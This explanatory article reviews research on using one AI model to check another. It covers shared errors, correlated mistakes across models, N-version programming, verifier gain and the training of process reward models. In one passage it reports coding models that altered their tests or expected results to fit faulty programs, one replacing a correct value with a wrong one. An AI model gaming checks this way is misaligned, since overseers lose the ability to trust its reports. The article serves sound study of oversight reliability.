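The researchers first tried a simpler form of the idea, which caught 23.9% of the false acceptances (2,809 errors) but wrongly withdrew 12.1% of the correct ones (1,064 answers). The full method caught more, reducing false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8% on average over the six models. False rejection, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 19% to about 36%. The published averages are not entirely consistent, since false acceptance after the repair is 39.5% in the results by dataset, which should cover the same 30 combinations.

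A checker can always reduce false acceptance by rejecting more answers, so a fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%, and a checker that rejects some of its accepted answers at random moves towards that score. The repair raised balanced accuracy from 55.2% to 59.8%, so the checkers got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, though they remained poor at it. On MedXpert-QA, balanced accuracy did not rise, so the method only made the checker stricter there.

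The repair used an average of 9.17 model calls per answer on the two datasets with full records, but devoting those calls to repetition worked less well. In a comparison on 1,103 cases, the repair accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76.0%, and nine blind re-derivations accepted 99.6%. The researchers ran these repetitions at a setting that makes a model's outputs nearly identical, so more varied samples might have done better.

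Copying the method also requires a source of rival answers, but Jin and colleagues do not specify what happens when the fresh answer repeats the original, as it usually did when the original was wrong. Checkers may also fail to use a good measurement. In a test on 40 images, the researchers gave the checkers the coordinate that settled, for example, whether an object was left or right of the centre. The checkers gave a correct verdict in 57.25% of attempts, compared with 44.25% when they received a true but irrelevant coordinate and 48.25% when they received none.

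### Sending the verdict back to the generator

In many systems, the checker's verdict and explanation go back to the generator with a request for a revised answer. Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the checker, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. In their published prompt, they ask the generator for "a corrected answer" and include no separate wording for answers the checker accepted, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

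MirageCheck, the better check, prevented the loop from doing harm, but accuracy after five rounds was 41.3%, practically the same as at the start. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, although for MedGemma it rose on three of the five datasets.

### Two programs with one definition

A shared definition can be harder to notice than a shared misperception, because the two derivations may look different. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a data pipeline in which two programs computed each of seven numbers before publication. The programs agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. People wrote this pipeline, so the failure can happen without language models.

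The pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's satellite catalogue and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). Two programs each counted seven kinds of discrepancy between them. One, a Python program, worked directly from the source files. The other queried a database of more than two million facts that the pipeline had built from those files. The run would have ended with an error if any pair of counts had differed.

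| Discrepancy | Both programs | Later count | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogues disagree on whether an object is still in orbit | 932 | 220 | Misread status codes |
| An object is missing from the main GCAT files | 900 | 622 | One file never downloaded |
| CelesTrak does not disclose that tracking was lost | 1,104 | 1,094 | An overlooked field |

The largest error came from a list of GCAT status codes taken to mean "gone". The code treated every other status as "still in orbit". But a GCAT status names the event that ended one phase of an object's flight, which may be a docking. GCAT ends its record for the spacecraft Gemini 8 when it docked with its target vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both are correct, but the pipeline counted them as a contradiction. Of the 932 supposed disagreements, 640 involved a docking, a transfer or a similar transition.

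The Python program and the script that built the other program's database both imported the list, so no input could have made the two programs disagree about what a code meant. The other two errors were unrelated to the list, but the comparison could not reveal them either, because it tested only how the programs processed the data they had.

Rovai found the errors by returning to the source, GCAT. Its published definitions of the status codes led to a corrected count of 261 disagreements. That count was also wrong, because the correction classed exploded and collided objects as destroyed, although in GCAT an object can survive a collision and begin a new phase. The later phases were in a file that the pipeline had never read. Including them removed 42 disagreements and added one, which gives 220. GCAT's list of each object's latest phase gives 219, and 208 objects appear in both results.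 Rovai treats 220 as the best available figure but accepts that another pass might change it.

Rovai also designed three automatic checks based on the first error, and the second error tested them. The first check requires every status code to have an assigned meaning. It caught nine unclassified codes in the original program but did not flag the correction, which gave the codes for explosions and collisions a wrong meaning. The second check compares the files the source lists with those the pipeline loaded. It found the missing catalogue but not the file of later phases, because Rovai had limited the comparison to the main catalogues. The third check groups the disagreements by status in a table. The table clearly showed the second error, but Rovai thought it confirmed the correction.

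A more cautious rule would have avoided most of the trouble. If the program had counted an object only when its code was on an explicit list of "gone" or "in orbit" codes, and made no claim about the rest, it would have reported 208 disagreements, all of which the later check confirmed.

### Asking a model for an independent path

Rovai then tested whether a language model would have written a better second path. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) received the defective code and wrote a second program for the same count. Some prompts asked for an "independent" path, some forbade shared code, and some included GCAT's definitions of the status codes. The models could not open files or search the web.

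Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932. Including the definitions made almost no difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them still returned the wrong count. The comments in one Opus program described the codes for explosions and collisions correctly, but the program then made the same comparison as the original. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the defect, because it stopped when it found unclassified codes and listed them.

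The experiment covers one task and one developer's models, with five attempts per model and prompt. Every model also saw the original program, and a blind re-derivation from GCAT's documentation alone might have done better. But the test is close to what happens when someone asks an assistant to "double-check this independently" with the first solution still in view. The new programs had their own variable names and comments, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken them for independent work.

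### Tests that share the program's mistake

When a coding model tests its own program, it usually has to work out what the correct output should be, a small re-derivation that can repeat the program's mistake. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune studied this in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), using finite element analysis, which calculates how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. Six models wrote programs, ran their own tests and submitted the results. The researchers examined all 249 submitted programs that failed the benchmark's independent checks.

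In 71 of them (28.5%), the model's tests shared an unvalidated assumption or error with the program. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in a task about how metal hardens under load. It used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed, and more tests of that kind would have passed too. The program failed four of the five benchmark checks.

Two other weaknesses were more common than shared errors. The tests covered too few situations in 182 of the 249 failures, and in 175 the model relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that many wrong programs also have. One failure could have several weaknesses. The rates also varied between models. Tests shared an error with the program in 16 of Kimi K3's 37 failures but in only 11 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 68. Three language models labeled the failures, but they gave identical sets of labels in only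 104 cases, and a fourth model settled the rest. The 28.5% figure is therefore approximate, and it describes only failed submissions.

In another 30 failures, the model changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy instead of correcting the program. In one of them, Kimi K3's re-derivation caught the error by giving the correct stress for a test, but the model then replaced that stress with a value that matched its faulty program. The practical remedy is to freeze the expected results as well as the answer.

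Hamdi and colleagues also had a separate model do the testing. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program, but could not see its source code or the programmer's conversation. With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 92.9% of the 85 submissions were correct, and 88.2% were correct with the roles reversed. In single attempts without testing, Astra scored 82.4% and Fable 87.1%. The trial did not include a comparison in which each model tested its own work with the same resources, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using a separate tester.

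It does show that some errors remained despite the separation. Every submission needed the tester's approval, and the tester approved six wrong ones from Astra. Four of those were on a single task, deriving the shape functions of one type of triangular element. Fifteen models together had solved that task in only 4 of 75 single attempts. As Rovai notes, software researchers established in the 1980s that separately written programs do not fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

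### Writing the same requirement in two languages

When both derivations misread a requirement in the same way, it may help to have them express it in different terms. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do. Their running example asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Qwen3.6-Flash attempted this specification 30 times. Its most common answer, given eight times, allowed −1 even when such a position existed. Only five attempts were correct, so a majority vote would have chosen the error.

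The method starts with ten draft specifications from the model. An algorithm cuts them into fragments and uses the fragments to build two small languages for that task. Both languages can express every draft, but the same draft has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The method accepts a specification only if a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

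Dai and colleagues measured shared errors by counting how often two wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning. On HumanEval+, a collection of programming tasks, this happened in 25.23% of pairs written in one ordinary language and 21.88% of pairs written across the two new ones. On the harder LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. Changing the language thus reduced the rate of shared errors by about an eighth on HumanEval+ and by more than two fifths on LiveCodeBench.

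The choice of the two languages matters. When the researchers built each language from a separate half of the drafts, without requiring the languages to differ in structure, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 15% lower in relative terms. The full method can still fail because both languages come from the same drafts. Most of its false acceptances occurred on tasks where none of the drafts was correct.

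The stricter rule also leaves most tasks without an accepted specification. It accepted one for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while majority voting accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%. Nearly a third of the specifications it accepted on LiveCodeBench were still wrong in the best of the three model settings, where 68.7% passed the researchers' correctness tests, compared with 60.8% under majority voting.

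Disagreement between the languages can also reveal that the question is unclear. One HumanEval+ task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't mention the case where the word to be rotated is empty. Most ordinary specifications required "true" for that case. In one of the new languages, all ten specifications required "true", but in the other, eight of ten required "false". The model looked confident within each language, and only the comparison showed that the user needed to clarify the question. The researchers came across this single case while inspecting results, so it doesn't establish how often the method finds ambiguities.

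### Which change removes which error

To judge whether a second derivation adds anything, it helps to find the last thing it has in common with the first. An error at or before that point will appear in both. In the satellite pipeline, this was a file of constants, which anyone could have found by listing what the two programs imported. With a language model, the shared source may be a sentence in the prompt or something in the model that no one can list.

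| What both derivations share | Changes that leave it in place | Changes that can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A reading of the question | A fresh session, a different calculation | Conventions written down by the person asking; a second formal version with a different structure |
| A definition or constant | A new program, another programming language | Checking each shared definition against its source; making no claim about unclassified cases |
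| A false fact or assumption | More tests by the same model | Expected results from a known solution or a trusted reference |
| A misperceived image | Hiding the answer, looking again | Measuring one feature that separates the rival answers; a measurement by other means |

The changes in the last column only sometimes work. The repaired image check still passed more than a third of wrong answers, and Rovai misread two codes even with the documentation open. A separate tester working from the description can correct a programmer's false assumption only if the tester doesn't share it.

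For the round table, the easiest safeguard is the line about rotations in the answer form. A row has no rotations, so the line gives a checker reason to reread the question. The person who asked the question should write that line. If the generator writes it after misreading the question, the line will describe seats in a row, and the checker will receive the misreading as part of its instructions.

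## How to choose the second model

Written conventions reduce one kind of shared error whichever model does the checking, but many other kinds depend on the choice of checker. If the generator is a large Claude model, the checker could be a new session of the same model, a smaller Claude model, or a model from OpenAI or Google. The checker can also be stronger or weaker than the generator. The usual advice is to pick another developer's model, on the assumption that separately built models make different mistakes.

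### The precedent from software

Engineers once assumed that programmers working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

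Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle measured at one of them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these values.

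Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small program. They concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

A repetition with language models had a similar outcome. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. When these were run on a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written by different agents and in different languages shared failures,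 many of which came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so separate authorship helped, though less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They studied more than 350 models, and their data included the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were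 42% and 13%.

These are the errors that a blind re-derivation misses. The percentages don't carry over to a question like the seating problem, because wrong answers can differ in more ways when there is no list of options. Part of the agreement may also come from wrong options that every model is prone to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and counts only the agreement beyond that. This correction helps to explain the errors, but the check misses a shared wrong answer whatever its cause.

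Kim and colleagues also examined what predicts whether two models agree on their errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On HELM, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, and accuracy mattered much more. By the published coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. Models from different companies can also agree on their errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

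Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 81.3% of them if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. If they agree on 90% instead, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

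CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement. And CAPA uses the probability a model gives each option, so it treats a model split 51 to 49 between two options as similar to one split 49 to 51, even though their top choices differ.

The researchers then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to up to 8,707 questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. Excluding a model from judging itself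 therefore doesn't remove the bias.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models being compared came from different developers. The cause is unclear. In a preliminary analysis, question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

### Current models

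Newer models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the labels 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

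Choosing models from different developers made no visible difference to error correlation in this experiment. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Two small Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

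Some of the errors that the leading models share may be errors in the labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly is marked wrong, and these cases make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes when judges make few real ones. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change in the correlation, but they reported this test for the small open models.

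Other evidence on model families is mixed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more similar than those of models from different families. Among 18 models, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found strong links within the Llama family, but it also found links between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belong to different families.

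Kuai and colleagues measured how much more often two models failed the same questions than the questions' difficulty would predict, giving more weight to questions that most models get right. Judges that shared more of these failures with a generator tended to be less reliable when they accepted that generator's answers on a separate set of questions (a rank correlation of 0.51). An ordinary correlation between the two models' results barely predicted this reliability (0.06). However, acceptances are also less reliable when a generator makes more mistakes, and these correlations do not separate the two effects. Shared failures on questions that other models find easy are still a useful warning against using one model to check the other.

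For some questions, no available model is a suitable checker. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that a group of 15 leading models all gave wrong answers to the same 16 of 480 questions. That is 3.3%, about 30 times the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The share was still higher than predicted when the group included only one model per developer.

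### What a checker adds

Verifier gain is the rise in the share of correct answers when only the answers a checker accepts are counted. Errors that the checker shares with the generator lower this gain. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. Two checkers each accept 90% of the correct answers, but one accepts 30% of the wrong answers and the other 70%. The share of correct answers rises from 60% to about 82% with the first checker and to about 66% with the second.

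| | Passes 30% of wrong answers | Passes 70% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 54 of 66 (81.8%) | 54 of 82 (65.9%) |
| Verifier gain | 21.8 points | 5.9 points |

The general formula, with *a* for the share of the generator's answers that are correct, *c* for the share of correct answers passed and *w* for the share of wrong answers passed, is

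gain = a(1 − a)(c − w) / (ac + (1 − a)w)

The gain is zero when the checker passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, even if its accuracy is high. The gain also depends on the generator. If the generator is already right 95% of the time, no checker could add more than 5 points, and the better checker in the table would add only 3.3. Gains can therefore be compared fairly only if the checkers judge the same answers.

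Lu and colleagues tested whether the gain from a single round of checking predicts the gain when a generator keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. They paired 12 models in all 144 combinations and allowed up to ten attempts per question. Predicted and actual gains matched more closely with ten attempts than with three. They can still differ when the generator always gets a question wrong, because even a checker that rejects most of its attempts will eventually accept one if the generator keeps trying. Leaving such questions unanswered avoids this.

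### The same model, a relative or an outsider

Lu and colleagues used verifier gain to compare these three choices. Their main analysis covered 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. All had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The study also included 16 base models, which had not been through that stage. The researchers gave each checker the question and the generator's response, and instructed it to act as a teacher marking a student's answer. The checker reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

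Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Jin and colleagues' results on medical images, where all six models favoured their own errors, are consistent with this.

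Part of the difference in gain may come from how strong the generators are, rather than from whether they are related to the checker. A strong model has few wrong answers to catch when it checks itself, but its average gain over other families includes weaker generators, which produce many more. A higher rate of false acceptance is better evidence of a bias towards familiar solutions, but it is not conclusive, because the errors of strong generators are harder for any checker to detect.

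The researchers measured similarity more directly in 12 of the smaller models. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and compared these lists for every pair of models. Among the 108 pairings across families, checkers accepted more wrong answers and improved results less when their own solutions resembled the generator's. In the 24 pairings within families, checkers also accepted more wrong answers as similarity increased, but the gains from checking were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure, based on the probability the checker assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result across families.

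The "families" in this study don't correspond to developers, and some pairings across families have a common ancestor because the DeepSeek models are Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. This probably makes the benefit of a truly separate model look smaller than it is. It is also a reason to find out what a model was built from before treating it as independent.

One possible reason strong models gain so little from checking their own solutions is that they already checked them while writing. Lu and colleagues searched the generators' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from checking themselves. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because a model can write such phrases without actually checking anything.

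Post-training for reasoning strengthened the pattern in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. It made models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but they gained less from checking their own answers because those contained fewer errors to find.

Across the nine sets of tasks, gains were larger for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They were smaller for matrix multiplication and for questions about common knowledge, social science and natural science, where checking takes much the same work or knowledge as answering.

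The study tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, using one round of checking and one prompt. Its ranking of the three choices is a reasonable starting point for larger models, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a second model from a different developer may now matter less.

### Ability against difference

The averages from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison between a strong checker, which shares many of the generator's errors, and a weaker one whose errors differ more. In this calculation, the generator picks the better of two responses 92% of the time, and the checker makes the same choice without seeing the generator's pick. The strong checker is also right 92% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the generator's. The weak checker is right 66% of the time, like the small open models, with a correlation of 0.07.

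| | Strong checker, similar errors | Weak checker, different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 60% | 45% |
| Correct answers failed | 4% | 33% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The weak checker catches more errors, but it also rejects a third of the correct answers, and the answers it accepts are no more reliable. This example has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. If many wrong answers were possible, a weak checker that didn't see the first model's answer would accept fewer wrong answers, but it would still reject correct answers to questions it cannot solve.

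Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they graded other models against one model's answers. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because the reference model shared some of their errors, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. A weak checker that sees the answer can instead be too lenient, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was on Humanity's Last Exam, where it seemed to accept what it could not evaluate.

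The judges' ability also explained most of the improvement when Kuai and colleagues combined three judges' verdicts. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%. Also reducing the weight of judges that shared errors with each other or with the generator raised it only to 88.2%. Song's review experiment is consistent with this, since a mixed pair of reviewers clearly beat two reviews by the weaker model but did not clearly beat two by the stronger one.

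Differences between models matter more when the candidates are about equally able. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models lost most of their advantage on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. A combined vote of the leading models and the small open models was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the leading models alone.

### A rule and a test of it

A sensible default is to choose a model from another developer that does the task about as well as the generator, or better. If the only models from other developers are much weaker, one may still be worth using when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and a person can review everything the model flags. Otherwise, a strong model from the generator's developer is likely to be more useful. Among models of similar ability, a new session of the generator is the last choice, though it is easy to set up and may still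 catch slips.

The rule to choose a checker unrelated to the generator may not hold for a particular job, and a small trial can test it. The trial needs questions from the actual work with established answers, and the generator's own answers to them. Each candidate checker judges the same answers under the same instructions, and someone counts the wrong answers it passes and the correct ones it fails. If a model related to the generator passes fewer wrong answers than an unrelated one and fails no more correct ones, it is the better checker for that job.

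A trial with few wrong answers can reveal only large differences between checkers. If a checker passes 12 of 40 wrong answers, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. A trial of this size can distinguish a checker that passes 30% of wrong answers from one that passes 70%, but not from one that passes 40%.

Comparing the candidate checkers answer by answer gives more information. Suppose one checker catches 15 errors that the other misses, and the other catches 4 that the first misses. If they were equally good at catching errors, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The result applies to those versions of the models and those instructions, so the trial has to be repeated when either changes.

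## How detectors of reasoning errors are trained

A few dozen labelled answers are enough to roughly compare existing checkers, and many thousands are enough to train a detector. To train one, a developer collects solutions, labels the errors in them, chooses a language model to start from, and trains it to predict the labels. The developer then sets a threshold, and any step or answer that scores below it counts as wrong.

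A detector might receive the faulty solution to the seating problem in three steps:

1. Six people can sit round the table in 5! = 120 ways.
2. The two people are neighbours in 4! = 24 of these.
3. That leaves 120 − 24 = 96 ways.

The error is in step 2 and carries over into step 3.

### Four kinds of detector

| Kind | Input | Output | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | The question and the whole solution | One score | Whether the final answer matches the answer key |
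| Process reward model | The question and the steps so far | A score for each step | Whether each step is correct |
| Critique writer | The question and the solution | A written critique, usually with a verdict | Example critiques, or people's grades and ratings |
| Activation reader | The generator's internal activity during a step | A score for the step | Whether the step is correct |

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021) describes an early outcome scorer. One version scored whole solutions and another scored every token (fragment of text). Labels for outcome scorers are easy to get because they come from an answer key, but they don't show which step is wrong.

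For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people follow detailed instructions to label individual steps of mathematical solutions. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, PRM800K, to train and test process reward models. Such labels are costly and extremely scarce, according to *R-PRM* (2025), so most developers try to produce them automatically.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

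The usual automatic method tests whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied it at Alibaba in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took about 500,000 questions with known answers, had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each, and split the solutions into steps at the blank lines. For each step, they gave a model the solution up to that point and had it write the rest eight times.

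The share of continuations that reach the right answer is the step's soft label. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds and "wrong" if none does. For the seating solution, the results might be:

| Step | Actually | Continuations that reach 72 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 120 seatings | Correct | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 2. Neighbours in 24 | Wrong | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct |
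| 3. 96 remain | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

In three of the eight continuations from step 2, the model corrects 24 to 48, because the neighbours can swap places, and gets 72. Step 2 therefore scores 3/8 although it is wrong, and the hard label puts the first error one step too late.

A correct step on a hard problem can be labeled wrong. If the model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from that step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time. With 32 continuations, this happens 3% of the time. But a wrong step that the model repairs in 5% of its attempts would then be labeled correct 81% of the time, up from 34% with eight continuations.

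Both errors have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method estimates the chance of eventual success, which depends on the model that finishes the solution, while the correctness of a step does not.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K. They used seven Qwen models to write the continuations, and the two sets of labels agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the human ones less often (63.1%) than labels from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion (66.5%). A more capable model fails less often after a correct step, but it can also recover from more wrong ones.

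A detector trained on these labels reproduces their faults. Xie and colleagues' detector gave 88.9 out of 100 to a solution step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10.

### Better labels

A language model can also label the steps by judging each one. Zhang and colleagues compared this with the other labelling methods by testing the trained detectors on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions for which the first wrong step, if any, is known. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector both finds the first error in faulty solutions and passes the error-free ones. A detector trained on 860,000 solutions with continuation labels scored 40.1. One trained on the same solutions with a language model's labels scored 46.5, and one trained on about 265,000 human-labelled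 samples from PRM800K scored 56.5.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods and kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained, but a detector trained on them did about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. All the models used to write, continue and judge the solutions belonged to the Qwen family, so an error common to that family could still get through the filter.

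Soft and hard labels gave similar results before the data were filtered, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A soft label of 0.75 for step 1 trains the detector to score an entirely correct step below 1. The more successful continuations Zhang and colleagues required before labelling a step correct, the worse the detectors became. This suggests that labelling correct steps as wrong did more harm than labelling wrong steps as correct when a continuation repaired the error.

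Xie and colleagues instead tried to stop repaired errors from raising a step's score. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step. A continuation that does so counts as a failure for that step. In the seating example, all three successes after step 2 depend on changing 24 to 48, so the step's score falls from 3/8 to 0.

This doesn't help with steps that are correct but whose continuations fail, so Xie and colleagues added a second stage. They trained a detector on the revised labels and had it score the training steps. Where the score differed from the label by more than 0.3, they replaced the label with the score. They then trained again and repeated the process with limits of 0.2 and 0.1.

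Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. The final detector scored the false claim that 481 is prime at 35.8 instead of 88.9, and the correct base-3 conversion at 89.1 instead of 40.3.

The second stage assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong, not the detector. Xie and colleagues justify this by arguing that little noise remains after the first stage. But in the set-up they used for training, the first stage raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The later gains suggest that replacing labels helped on balance, but a mistake the detector makes consistently can become part of its own training data.

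V and colleagues list other sources of step labels. AutoCV first trains an outcome scorer, then looks for steps where the scorer's confidence drops. If adding step 2 lowered confidence from 0.8 to 0.3, that step would be suspect. FoVer labels steps with formal verification tools, so it doesn't rely on a model to judge each step, but it requires problems that those tools can handle.

### Training without step labels

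Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a process reward model from final-answer labels alone. They assume that a solution is correct only if every step is, so a wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong. The detector estimates the probability that an error has occurred by each step. These estimates, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, combine into one estimate for the solution:

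combined estimate = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / [exp(*p*₁/α) + … + exp(*p*ₙ/α)]

Steps with higher estimates get more weight, and α determines how much more. Suppose the detector gives the three seating steps error probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With α = 1, the combined estimate is 0.71, between their average of 0.6 and their maximum of 0.9. The final answer is wrong, so training moves the combined estimate towards 1, mainly by raising the estimates for steps 2 and 3. Step 1 also appears in solutions that reach 72, and training on those lowers its estimate again.

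Using only the maximum step score would express the weakest-link idea more directly, but in preliminary experiments the detector then gave useful scores only at the last step, where the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong. Giving every step some weight prevents this.

With the larger of two base models, this method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method that used no human step labels. Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the benchmark's four parts, which may have raised the score slightly. They acknowledge that the method still trails detectors trained on human step labels, and that its basic assumption fails when flawed reasoning reaches a right answer.

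### From a language model to a scorer

Developers usually start with a language model that already handles the subject, because a detector has to follow a solution before it can judge it. Zhang and colleagues started from versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a number at the end of each step. They then trained the model to bring these numbers closer to the labels. They left out all steps after the first wrong one, because correctness is hard to define for a step that depends on an error.

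Xie and colleagues kept the part of the model that predicts text and added special markers for "correct" and "incorrect" to the vocabulary. The detector scores each step using the probabilities it gives these markers at the end of the step. This keeps the task closer to the base model's original training.
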